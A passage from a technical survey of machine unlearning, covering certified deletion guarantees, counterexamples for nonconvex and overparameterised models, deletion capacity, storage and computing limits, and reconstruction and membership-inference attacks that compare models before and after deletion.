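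| Fine-tuning after deletion | 1.07 | Retain set | 1 | 0 |
| Retraining | −0.1 | Retain set | −1 | 0 |

Including the record in the data moves the top of the hump from 0 to −0.154. The starting point is then on the right-hand slope, so training reaches the right-hand minimum. Fine-tuning on R removes the record's direct effect, moving w from 1.07 to 1, but w stays to the right of the hump.

The curvature at w = 1 is 8. A provider who used that as μ in the convex bound would conclude that the retrained model is at distance zero, when it is 2 away. Hiding a distance of 2 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7, which would make the weight useless.

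How much the weight reveals depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows R and the starting point can work out that retraining gives −1, so a published weight of 1 proves that other data was involved. Suppose instead that training starts at a random point between −1 and 1 that the observer doesn't know. Retraining then ends at −1 or 1 with equal probability. Training with the record and then fine-tuning ends at 1 for every start above −0.154, so it ends there with probability 57.7%. These probabilities satisfy a certificate with ε = 0.17 and δ = 0, even though the provider added no noise.

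This protection soon fails as the forget set grows. Three such records together add −1.8w, steep enough to remove the left-hand minimum. Every starting point then leads to the right, so fine-tuning always returns 1, while retraining still returns −1 half the time. No certificate with δ below 0.5 can hold, whatever its ε.

### Other routes for the record's influence

A record can also matter long after training has stopped using it. In the example, suppose the step size is 0.1 and training uses the record only in the first four steps. Those steps move w from −0.1 to 0.044, just past the hump, and all later steps, which use R alone, carry it to 1. With only three such steps, w would have reached −0.012 and gone back to −1. The record's terms added 4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 to w. Subtracting them at the end gives 0.76, which is still on the wrong side of the hump, because the record also changed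 the points at which training computed all later gradients.

Some of F's influence lies outside the weights. The optimiser Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. At a common setting, the average of squares still gives a gradient from 1,000 steps ago 37% of its initial weight. If the provider resumes training with these averages, F still affects the size of each step. The provider may also have chosen a checkpoint, a learning rate or a stopping time by comparing runs that included F. Retraining with the same settings then keeps a choice that depended on F. A choice among 16 settings carries at most four bits of information, but one bit is enough to show whether a particular record was present.

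Even retraining does not remove information that F shares with R, as with the two sisters in the genetic study. If a retained record is nearly identical to the deleted one and also adds −0.6w, retraining from −0.1 ends at 1.07.

### Models that fit every record

In the example, fine-tuning had a nonzero gradient to follow at first. For a model with enough weights to fit all its training data exactly, the gradient may be zero from the start. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that such a model already minimises the retain-set loss before unlearning begins.

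Suppose a linear model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The retained record has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, and the deleted record has inputs (1, 0) and target 2. The original model's weights, (2, 0), fit both records, but any two weights that sum to 2 fit the retained record. Gradient descent from zero on the retained record alone would have ended at (1, 1). The two models agree on the retained record, but for a new input (1, −1) the original predicts 2 and the retrained model predicts 0.

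Block and colleagues prove that methods built on loss gradients cannot make this correction when the model fits every record exactly, because the gradients on both F and R are then zero. Any update that multiplies these gradients by matrices and adds random noise therefore changes the model only by the added noise. The proof applies only to losses that reach their minimum at an exact fit. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the model grows more confident, so its gradients become small but never reach zero.

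Real networks can get stuck in a similar way. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) deleted 2,000 aeroplane photographs from the CIFAR-10 training set and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the remaining data for ten epochs. The network still classified every deleted photograph correctly, whereas retrained networks misclassified 9.5% of them. A membership inference attack flagged 99.9% of the deleted photographs as training data, compared with 77.5% after retraining.

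Block and colleagues propose a more specific target, the simplest model that fits R, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the linear example this is (1, 1), the same as the retrained model. To approach it, their algorithm alternates ordinary training on R with steps that shrink the weights. These steps change the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the predictions on retained records unchanged.

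If the simplest model is unique and the algorithm reaches it exactly, the result depends only on R. The algorithm then satisfies, with ε = δ = 0, the looser kind of certificate, which accepts any reference computed from R alone. Block and colleagues prove that solving their simplified problem reaches a simplest model for linear models and for networks made of linear layers. For two-layer networks with nonlinear units, they prove only that the result fits R and needs no more active units than there are retained records. This doesn't show that the result is independent of F, because the surviving units keep the first-layer weights they learned from the full data. The simplest model also isn't always unique, as in the one-weight example, where −1 and 1 are equally simple.

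One of their experiments used coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. The colour always matched the digit in the retain set, but not in the forget set. A model retrained on the retain set learns to classify by colour, which is easier to learn than shape. The original model had to learn shapes, which also classify every retained image correctly, so fine-tuning had little error to correct. After ten epochs with a tenth of the retain set, fine-tuned models gave the answer that matched the colour on 73% of the training images, while models produced by Block and colleagues' method did so on 100%. Two methods that also push the model away from its old answers on the forget set reached 100% too.

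### When the order of training matters

Companies usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one unlearning procedure can work for models that went through the same stages in different orders. They define "retrain equivalence" as having an average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on test data that is below a chosen tolerance. They study "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on F. The simplest is gradient ascent, which takes steps that increase the loss on F.

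The theorem concerns linear regression trained in two stages. Each stage fits its own data, with a penalty that keeps the weights near their previous values. In an example with one weight, each stage minimises (w − y)² + (w − w_previous)², so the weight ends halfway between its previous value and the target y. Stage A has target 1 and stage B has target 3. Starting from zero, A then B gives 0.5 and then 1.75, while B then A gives 1.5 and then 1.25. If A is to be deleted, retraining on B alone gives 1.5 in either case.

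Gradient ascent on A's record pushes w away from 1. With a step size of 0.05, each step multiplies the distance from 1 by 1.1.

| Steps of gradient ascent | A then B | B then A | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.46 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.05 | 2.68 | 1.5 |

Seven steps are about right for one model, but the other starts above 1.5 and gets further away. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the target y, so the gap between the models also grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. With many weights, the gap grows this way in every direction that the forget set's inputs span. Yu and colleagues show that the squared difference in predictions after t steps eventually grows at least in proportion to (1 + ρ)^(2t), where ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set, the step size and the initial gap. From some point on, at most one of the two models can be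 within the tolerance.

The exponential growth is partly due to gradient ascent itself, which has no natural stopping point and would move even a single model away from its target. Another part of the proof shows a more general obstacle. For a linear model, gradients on F never change the weights in directions perpendicular to F's inputs, so any gap in those directions remains regardless of the number or size of the provider's steps.

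Yu and colleagues assume the same retrained target for every order. That is reasonable if the forget set is a whole stage and the other stages keep their order. If R contains stages in different orders, the order is part of the training algorithm under the usual certificate. Each history then has its own retrained model, so two unlearned models may differ and both be correct.

The experiments avoid this problem. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on instructions, facts about fictitious authors and maths problems, always in that order. They added a fourth stage, which taught the models to refuse unsafe requests, at one of four positions in the sequence, and then unlearned it. The table shows how much the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell after one epoch of gradient ascent, so a larger number means more forgetting.

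| Model | Refusals learned first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, forgetting was slowest when the models had just learned the refusals. As a side effect, gradient ascent changed the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on school maths problems by −22.5 to +5.9 points, depending on when it had learned to refuse. Different starting points don't fully explain this variation, since some pairs of Llama models with nearly identical initial predictions also diverged.

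In a smaller test of how far forgetting spreads, Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of a harmful answer and one refusal, in all six possible orders, and then made it unlearn one phrasing. Both phrasings became less likely in the two orders that began with the unlearned phrasing, while in the other four only the unlearned phrasing did.

Because high costs limited repeated runs to the smaller models, the exact figures for the larger ones are uncertain. The experiments also don't compare any model with a retrained one. They show that the four histories produce different models, so one procedure cannot bring all four close to the same target.

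The paper concludes that no unlearning method for models trained in stages can have all three of these properties: being local, independent of the training history and equivalent to retraining. This goes further than the theorem, which covers gradient ascent on linear models. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, as SISA does, and certified methods with stronger assumptions or access. Most methods with proofs are therefore unaffected. But access to R isn't enough by itself, as fine-tuning in the one-weight example shows.

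### Slightly altered photographs

Even if an unlearned model gives the right answers on the deleted records themselves, it may behave differently near them. Hsu and colleagues add a little random noise to a deleted photograph many times and count how often each model still recognises it. They define residual knowledge as

r = Pr[unlearned model gives the true label] / Pr[retrained model gives the true label]

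where the probabilities are over the noise. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises altered copies more often than the retrained one.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, on a small version of it with 200 training images in each of five classes, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. In each case they deleted half the images of one class. On the small dataset, they used a method that approximates the network by a linear model. There, r was above 1 for 11% of the deleted images with noise of 0.013, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and for 48% with noise of 0.031. On CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning with noisy gradients, the figures were 8.5% and 7%.

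These percentages are hard to interpret without a control. Two networks retrained on the same data from different random starts would also disagree on some images, and r would exceed 1 for some of them. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model only with itself, which gives r = 1 by definition. The plain fine-tuning results are stronger evidence, because their average r stayed well above 1, close to that of the original model.

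Hsu and colleagues designed a method called RURK to reduce residual knowledge. It fine-tunes the model on R while penalising it for recognising noisy copies of deleted images. On CIFAR-10, RURK lowered r, but by too much.

| Model | Errors on deleted photos, no noise | Errors, noise 0.031 | Disagreement with retrained model, no noise | Disagreement, noise 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 16.6% | 10.2% | 25.9% |
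| Retrained | 10.2% | 26.7% | – | – |
| Noisy gradient descent | 13.6% | 90.9% | 18.4% | 80.1% |
| RURK | 11.1% | 61.9% | 15.2% | 53.1% |

With the stronger noise, RURK misclassified more than twice as many deleted photographs as the retrained model did. The original model, before any unlearning, disagreed with the retrained model less than RURK did. Hsu and colleagues consider r below 1 more tolerable than r above 1. But an observer can also use unusually poor recognition as a clue, and a two-sided certificate limits deviations in both directions.

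The paper's proof does not establish its further claim that such disagreement is inevitable even for certified methods. A lemma shows that the unlearned and retrained distributions differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) with probability *at most* 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), but the later propositions treat this upper bound as the actual probability. Exact unlearning is a counterexample. It satisfies a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, for which the formula gives 3.2%, yet its two distributions are identical. The main proposition also assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs.

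A certificate for the weights also limits how much the probability of each prediction on an altered photograph can change. It does not guarantee that one unlearned network and one retrained network will make the same prediction, and even two exactly retrained networks may differ.

### What remains open

It is not known whether a provider can compute a useful bound on influence for nonconvex training without retraining. The residual gradient cannot provide one, and neither can any other quantity computed only from the final weights and R. In the one-weight example, a model can reach w = 1 by retraining from 0.1, or by training with the deleted record from −0.1 and then fine-tuning. The weights and R are the same in both cases, so any such quantity has the same value. A useful bound would have to use the starting point, a record of the training path or the probabilities of different outcomes.

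Many practical methods avoid this question by not offering a proof. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, write that provable guarantees depend heavily on "impractical assumptions such as convexity". They add a constant to the curvature so that the Hessian is always invertible, and reuse earlier calculations when a new request resembles a previous one, which makes deletion 82 times faster. They derive the link between similar records and similar gradients for squared loss, but rely on experiments for deep networks. Making the Hessian invertible does not show which minimum retraining would reach.

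A second problem is how to follow the training path without the bound growing exponentially. The Rewind-to-Delete bound can grow by a factor of 1 + ηβ at every step. In the one-weight example, the step size η is 0.1 and the largest curvature β is about 10, so this factor is about 2 and the bound grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ over 100 steps. The actual runs, however, are never much more than 2 apart. At each step, small gaps between them grow by a factor of about 1.4 near the hump but shrink to a fifth of their size close to a minimum.

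No bound can avoid the growth for every nonconvex loss, because runs that start on opposite sides of a hump separate. A bound based on the curvature encountered during training could be much tighter, but it would require the curvature between the original run and the retraining run, and the provider doesn't have the retraining run. Another approach would be to bound how often F changes the destination. In the example, the single record changes it only for starts between −0.154 and 0, which is 7.7% of random starts between −1 and 1. No one has a general way to calculate that share for a large network.

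Researchers also disagree about whether the weights or the behaviour should match. Very different weights can produce identical predictions, as when the units in a hidden layer are reordered together with their connections. If the one-weight model uses only w² for its predictions, anyone who sees only its outputs can't tell a weight of −1 from a weight of 1. Someone with access to the weights could still read the sign and learn something about the deleted record.

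*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) studies the deletion of whole classes and aims for predictions like a retrained model's. Many methods only lower the probability of the deleted class. But a network that has never seen a cat will probably label one as a dog rather than a lorry, and an attack can check whether the remaining probabilities follow this pattern. The paper's method adjusts these probabilities according to how similar the classes are. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the gap to retrained models under this attack by 46% compared with the best earlier method.

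An average over test data can also hide a single prediction that reveals the deletion. If one prediction in 10,000 is off by 1 and the rest match, the average squared difference is 0.0001, yet an observer who knows which input to try can detect the deletion every time. A guarantee would have to cover every sequence of queries people might send and, if the provider publishes the weights, the weights as well.

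## How many deletions can any method support?

Deletion capacity is the largest number of records a provider can remove while the certificate holds and the model stays accurate. Sekhari and colleagues, who introduced it, measure accuracy by excess risk, which is the model's average loss on new records minus the lowest average loss any weights could reach. The capacity is the largest m for which the expected excess risk stays below a limit α, such as 0.01, even if someone who sees the training data picks the worst forget set of up to m records. Stored information and computing time also limit the number of deletions, even when accuracy does not.

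### Accuracy

Even retraining can support only a limited number of deletions. Suppose each record z is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the model is a single weight w with loss (w − z)². The best weight is 1/2, and the excess risk is (w − 1/2)². Retraining returns the average of the remaining tosses. If the m deleted records are all 1s, that average falls by about m/(2(n − m)). Deleting a sixth of the records this way lowers the average by about 0.1, which gives an excess risk of about 0.01.

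Other methods can't do much better. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing on 1. If someone deletes 200 of the 1s from 1,000 tosses, about 400 tosses of each kind remain. The same is true if the coin has a 40% chance of landing on 1 and someone deletes 200 of the 0s. An exact method has to treat both cases alike, so its estimate of that chance is off by at least 0.1 for one of the coins. Sekhari and colleagues extend this kind of argument to certified unlearning. For ε = 1 and δ up to 0.005, they construct a strongly convex loss and a data distribution for which the capacity is at most cn, where c is less than 1, even if the provider keeps the whole retain set.

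This limit depends on the worst-case choice of forget set. If we delete 900,000 of a million fair coin tosses at random, the average of the rest is still typically within 0.002 of 1/2. The limit therefore doesn't apply when a designer can assume random deletions, but people who have their data deleted often have something in common.

The number of weights d also matters. The length of the noise vector grows with √d · m/n under plain differential privacy, but with √d · m²/n² after a Newton step. It stays below a fixed limit only if m is at most about n/√d with differential privacy, or about n/d^(1/4) with the Newton step. The table compares the two for a million records.

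| Weights d | Differential privacy, n/√d | Newton step, n/d^(1/4) | Storage for the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 316,000 | 40 kilobytes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 400 megabytes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 4 terabytes |

The capacities leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio between the columns means more than the numbers themselves.

Huang and Canonne prove that differential privacy can't do better than the n/√d rate. If the provider stores nothing besides the model, they find a capacity, up to constant factors, of

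εnα/√(d · ln(1/δ)) for convex losses

εn√α/√(d · ln(1/δ)) for strongly convex losses

The proof turns a limit for single records into one for groups. Copying each of n/m records m times gives a dataset of n records. A method that hides any m records in this larger dataset also hides each original record in the smaller one, so it can't be more accurate than ordinary differential privacy on n/m records. Hiding any 1,000 records out of a million is therefore at least as hard as training privately on 1,000 records.

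Huang and Canonne state the limit for every method that keeps no side information. However, their proof requires the published model to be differentially private for groups of m, which need not hold if the provider uses F to correct the model. For example, if the model is the average of the records, a provider who knows n can subtract F's records exactly. For records of bounded length, the capacity is then a fixed share of n in any dimension. The proof therefore applies only to methods that ignore F, and a designer can avoid the limit by using F when the request arrives.

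Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, remove the dependence on d for a much wider class of losses, but their provider must keep the retain set. Like Neel and colleagues' provider, it continues training on R and then adds noise. The permitted distance to the minimum shrinks as 1/√d, which cancels the growth of the noise vector. For strongly convex losses with bounded data gradients, the capacity is at least a constant times n√α. Known limits on estimating a mean from partly corrupted data show that no method can improve on this rate.

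These results assume that F comes from the same population as the rest of the data. If the deleted records are arbitrary outliers, they mainly increase computing time. Accuracy is easier to maintain in that case, because R is a clean sample and a model trained on it works well whatever F contained.

### Can anything beat retraining on accuracy?

A provider that keeps R could also retrain from scratch. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, show that this is close to the best possible. They also correct a mistake in Allouah and colleagues' accuracy proof, which leaves the rate above intact. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is about

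1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

The upper and lower bounds differ by at most a constant times the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. The first term is the ordinary error from having only n records, and the second is the error added by deletion. With a million records, the second term is smaller than the first until m exceeds about 1,000.

Retraining has a deletion cost of (m/n)², so other methods can improve on it only through the exponential factor. With 10,000 weights and ε = 1, that factor is 0.9998. Halving the deletion cost would require an ε of about 3,500, which is too large for the certificate to guarantee anything of practical value.

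The lower bound uses a packing argument, which counts how many distinguishable answers fit into a space. Suppose 99% of the population's records are zero vectors and the other 1% all equal some vector v. In a sample of 100,000, about 1,000 records are nonzero. Someone who may delete 5,000 records can almost certainly remove all the nonzero ones, leaving 95,000 zeros whatever v was. The population's mean is still 0.01v, so an accurate model has to reflect v.

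The unlearning algorithm has access to v because it receives F, but the certificate requires its output to be nearly as likely when it runs on the zeros alone. Suppose we draw a small ball around 0.01v for each of many possible vectors v, so that no two balls overlap. If the algorithm is accurate, its output lands in the ball for the actual v at least three-quarters of the time. With δ = 0, the run on zeros must then land in each ball with probability at least about ¾e^(−ε). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there can be at most about (4/3)e^ε balls, which allows only three at ε = 1.

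In d dimensions, the number of balls that fit grows like (0.01/radius)^d. To keep that number below e^ε, the radius must be roughly 0.01e^(−ε/d), and the method's error must be about that large. Squaring this error gives the second term of the formula, apart from constants. The d becomes d + 2 because the method must also be accurate on data that really is all zeros.

At very large ε, Regehr and colleagues' matching algorithm is more accurate than retraining because it keeps most of what the original model learned from F. It usually returns a point close to the original model, which was trained on F as well, and occasionally returns a random point from a wider ball around the retrained model. The certificate permits this when ε is much larger than d.

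The lower bound holds for every δ up to 1/5, even if the provider has unlimited storage and computing time. A designer can avoid it by not requiring accuracy after the worst possible deletion, since few requests would remove every informative record.

### Stored information

Some methods, most commonly gradient ascent on F, receive only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that such methods cannot work for every learning algorithm, because training may discard information that a later deletion needs. This problem is separate from the dependence on training order that Yu and colleagues found.

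One algorithm learns a cut-off on a line by returning the leftmost positive example. Suppose one dataset has positive examples at 10, 11 and 950, and another at 10, 900 and 950. Training returns 10 for both. If someone deletes the example at 10, retraining returns 11 for the first dataset and 900 for the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and forget set in both cases, so its output must have the same distribution.

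Radić and colleagues turn this into a bound on ε. Suppose k datasets give the same model, but their retrained models are far apart after the same deletion. Draw a region around each retrained model so that the regions don't overlap. Suppose also that the method, when given a retrained model and an empty request, returns something outside the right region with probability at most u. This condition excludes methods that return random numbers. In terms of the ordinary certificate with δ = 0, the result is

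ε ≥ ln k + ln(1 − u)

ε ≥ ln((k − 1)/k) − ln u

The first bound holds because the single output distribution must give each of the k regions a probability of at least e^(−ε)(1 − u), and these probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The second holds because, for at least one region, the output falls outside it with probability at least (k − 1)/k, while the certificate allows at most e^ε · u. With u = 0.01, ε must be at least 3.9 for two datasets and at least 6.9 for a thousand. The paper's theorem uses Rényi divergence and also covers datasets whose models are only nearly the same.

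The problem extends beyond cut-offs. If a model is the median of an odd number of values between −c and c, two datasets with the same median can have medians up to c apart after one deletion and up to 2c apart after two. For a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, one deletion can likewise leave the retrained weights arbitrarily far apart, so Gaussian noise of any fixed size cannot give a finite ε that covers every dataset.

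A model could avoid all this by storing the whole training set in its weights. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much it has to store, measured by the mutual information I(M; S), the number of bits that the model M reveals about a randomly drawn dataset S. Let W₁, W₂ and so on be the retrained models for a list of possible requests. The main theorem has the form

I(M; S) ≥ Σ (new bits in Wᵢ, given the earlier W's and the requests) − allowance for errors

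In the cut-off example, deleting the leftmost positive example reveals the second, deleting the first two reveals the third, and so on. Each request can therefore add new information.

Suppose there are N = 1,000,000 possible positions and n = 1,000 records, and the provider wants to support up to m = 100 deletions. In the paper's construction, the ordinary model carries log₂(N/n) ≈ 10 bits about the dataset. A model that supports forget-only deletion needs on the order of m · log₂(N/n) bits, which is about 997 if it makes no errors. If ε = 1 and an empty request changes the model 1% of the time, the certificate allows a wrong answer up to 2.7% of the time, and the minimum falls to about 950 bits.

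That is only about 120 bytes, which would easily fit in a separate file. But the model's original format, a single cut-off among a million positions, can hold at most 20 bits, so the information can't fit there. The result doesn't rule out forget-only unlearning for large neural networks, which may have room for the necessary information. It also doesn't specify what a network should store or how an unlearning algorithm would find it.

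In ridge regression, a small amount of extra storage can solve the problem. Suppose each record belongs to one category and has a label of −1 or 1. The weight for a category is the sum of its labels divided by the number of records plus the penalty. With a penalty of 1, a category with one label of each kind has weight 0, and so does a category with three of each. If someone deletes a label of 1, the retrained weight is −1/2 in the first category and −1/6 in the second. We can't compute the retrained weight from the model and the deleted record alone, but we can if we also store the number of records in each category.

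Radić and colleagues prove that ridge regression can need up to (n/8) · log₂ 3 bits for single deletions, minus the allowance for errors, even when every fitted weight is zero. For 8,000 records, that is about 1,585 bits. Analyses should not assume that the provider keeps only the model. The counts in this example are the diagonal of the unpenalized Hessian, so second-order methods that store the Hessian already have them.

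In *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms*, Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues (2025) study how much a provider must store if it may keep any information, not just a model. In their main task, the provider must determine whether some rule in a given class perfectly fits all the records that remain after an arbitrary set of deletions. They prove that the provider must store at least on the order of as many bits as the class's eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, two rules in the class agree on all earlier inputs but disagree on that one.

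The class of cut-offs on a line of a million positions has an eluder dimension of 1,000,000, because neighbouring cut-offs disagree at only one position. Its VC dimension, the usual measure of how much data a class needs for learning, is only 1. A class can therefore be very easy to learn and still require a great deal of storage for deletion. The bound applies mainly to exact unlearning and depends only on the class of rules. Radić and colleagues' bounds depend on the particular learning algorithm, so they can differ between two algorithms that use the same class.

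The provider can avoid the eluder bound by moving some of the storage to its users. In *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023), the provider gives each record's owner a small piece of data, called a ticket, which the owner returns with a deletion request. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the storage needed with tickets depends on the star number, the largest number of inputs for which some rule's answer can change on any one of them without changing on the others. For cut-offs it is 2, because only the answers for the two inputs nearest the cut-off, one on each side, can change alone.

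Even with tickets, the storage has to grow with the number of records, except for trivial classes. The scheme also doesn't work for anyone who loses their ticket.

The system-aware definition of Lu and colleagues offers another way around the limit on deletions, because it lets the provider discard most of the data after training.

### Computing time

*When to Forget?* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) established the first upper and lower bounds on how long the fastest unlearning method needs for the hardest loss. The bounds apply to strongly convex losses when the provider can't use the forget data at deletion time. Comparing the unlearning time with that of full retraining gives three regimes: adding noise is enough, unlearning is substantially faster than retraining, or no method can be faster than retraining.

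An example with gradient descent shows how these regimes arise. Suppose there are a million records and 10,000 weights, and the ratio of largest to smallest curvature is 10. Each step then multiplies the distance to the minimum by 9/11. If retraining starts at a distance of 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, it takes 23 steps. Retraining needs no noise because it never uses the forget set.

Unlearning starts much closer to the minimum, but the provider has to add noise to hide the remaining error. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise vector is about 485 times as long as the distance it hides. To keep the vector's length at or below 0.01, the provider must get within about 0.00002 of the minimum. If the smallest curvature and the longest record gradient are both 1, deleting m records moves the minimum by up to about 2m/n.

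| Records deleted | Starting distance | Unlearning steps | Retraining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 12 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 23 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 35 | 23 |

Unlearning 1% of the data takes longer than retraining in this example. A looser certificate or fewer weights would make unlearning faster relative to retraining, which fits the factors that Van Waerebeke and colleagues identify: the dimension, the number of deletions and the privacy constraints.

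A designer could most easily drop the assumption that the forget data is unavailable. At the original minimum, the retain set's gradient is the negative of the forget set's, so if 1,000 people leave a dataset of a million, the provider can compute the first gradient from 1,000 records instead of 999,000. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) uses this approach. Variance reduction is a standard technique that combines an exact gradient at one point with low-compute corrections from randomly chosen records. The Newton step also drops this assumption, because it uses F and the stored Hessian, and the compute it needs does not depend on the number of retained records.

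Allouah and colleagues define computational deletion capacity as the largest number of records that a method can remove within a time budget T. For their gradient-descent method on data from the usual population, this capacity grows exponentially with T because each step shrinks the error by a constant factor.

A single outlier can reduce this capacity to zero. Suppose the model is an average, 999 records average 0, and one record is 1,000,000. The trained model is then 1,000, so when that record is deleted, the provider starts 1,000 away from the correct value of 0. Retraining from almost any sensible starting point would be faster. A larger outlier increases this distance without limit, so no fixed time budget is enough for every possible forget set.

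Two changes to training avoid this. The provider can use a loss whose gradients have a fixed maximum length, so that no record can move the model very far. Or it can use Allouah and colleagues' robust training, which sorts the records' gradients separately for each weight and discards the m largest and m smallest before averaging the rest. The trained model then stays close to the retain-set minimum whatever the outliers are. In a regression test with 1,000 records, deletion was up to ten times slower after ordinary training than after robust training.

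The proof for robust training covers forget sets of up to a third of the data or a fraction 12/(5(κ − 1)), whichever is smaller, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. At κ = 100, the limit is about 2.4% of the data. The provider also has to choose how much to discard before it knows how many people will request deletion.

For neural networks, the closest argument to a general time limit comes from Dolgova and Stich. It concerns guarantees that hold for every starting model, so a method can avoid the limit by using information about how the model was trained. Even for strongly convex losses, researchers have no limit on the number of deletions that accounts for accuracy, certificate and time budget together. Regehr and colleagues also leave open whether a provider can reach the best possible accuracy without a full pass over the data.

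## What can someone learn by comparing a model before and after deletion?

Suppose a provider publishes the exact sum of everyone's records, which is 500. Alice asks the provider to delete her record, and it publishes the new sum, 430. Retraining without her record would also give 430, so the deletion is exact, with ε = δ = 0. But anyone who saw both sums can subtract them to learn that Alice's value was 70, which they couldn't have learned from the first sum alone.

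Adding noise doesn't always help. Suppose the provider adds random noise to the first sum, 500. The noise happens to be 12, so the provider publishes 512. When Alice leaves, it subtracts her value and publishes 442. The first release can be differentially private, and the second has the same distribution as a fresh noisy sum of the remaining records, so the certificate still has ε = 0. But both numbers contain the same noise, so an observer who subtracts one from the other gets Alice's exact value, 70.

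Drawing new noise for the second release fixes this. More generally, if training is differentially private and the provider retrains with fresh random draws, nothing in the second model comes from Alice's record. The ε of the original training then limits what the two models together reveal about her.

### Recovering a record from the weights

The Newton update's step s satisfies Hs = g, so someone who has the weights from before and after deletion can multiply the step by the curvature H to recover the deleted record's gradient g. In the one-weight ridge example, multiplying the step of 3/7 by the curvature of 6 gives the gradient, 2.571.

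With more weights, the gradient can reveal the whole record, because the gradient of squared loss is the record's input multiplied by the model's error. For example, the least-squares line fitted to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7) has slope 2.2 and intercept −0.8. After someone deletes the last point, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, so the old weights minus the new ones are (1.2, −0.8). The curvature matrix of the original data has rows (14, 6) and (6, 4), and multiplying it by this difference gives (12, 4). The second entry is the retrained line's error on the deleted point, because the intercept's input is always 1. Dividing the first entry by this error gives the deleted input, 12/4 = 3. The retrained line predicts 3 there, so the target was 3 + 4 = 7.

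An attacker who lacks the training data doesn't know the curvature matrix, but she can estimate it from a sample of public records from the same population. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang et al., 2024) assumes she has such a sample and both sets of weights. She divides by the intercept's entry to remove the overall scale, so she doesn't need to know how many records the provider used.

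They tested the attack on census income data from New York, California and Texas, and on three sets of small images. They deleted one record at a time, retrained the model in full, and compared the reconstruction with the true record. For linear regression on income, the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Models this simple would normally seem safe to publish. These models explained only about 28–31% of the variation in income, and an ordinary membership inference attack on a single model did little better than guessing.

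The method also works, less precisely, when the loss isn't squared. If a classifier has one intercept per class, the attacker can also read the label from the gradient, because only the correct class's intercept has a negative gradient. If the linear model sits on top of a fixed network that turns inputs into features, the attacker first recovers the features and then searches for an input that produces them. Bertran and colleagues used this approach to reconstruct recognisable CIFAR-10 photographs from models that classified only about half of new photographs correctly. The attack was weaker against support vector machines with random features, doing about as well as picking the public record whose prediction had changed most.

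If several records are deleted at once, the calculation gives the sum of their gradients, which makes each record harder to isolate. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) extends this kind of attack to deep neural networks.

### Detecting a deletion from predictions alone

Most services show predictions and keep the weights private. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, asked whether someone who already has a person's record can tell from predictions that the provider trained on it and later deleted it. If the model predicts the right dose of a drug for patients with some disease, learning that the person's record was used for training reveals that the person has the disease.

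Their attacker trains her own models on similar data, deletes records from them, and uses the changes in their confidence scores to train a classifier that distinguishes deleted records from records that were never in the data. The table gives the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deleted record above a random record that was never used. Guessing gives 0.5. The provider trained on 5,000 records by default, deleted one, and retrained from scratch.

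| Data | Model | Accuracy gap between training and test data | AUC from the original model alone | AUC from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | 1.9 points | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult | Small neural network | 0.4 points | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY | Logistic regression | 6.9 points | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.3 points | 0.496 | 0.511 |
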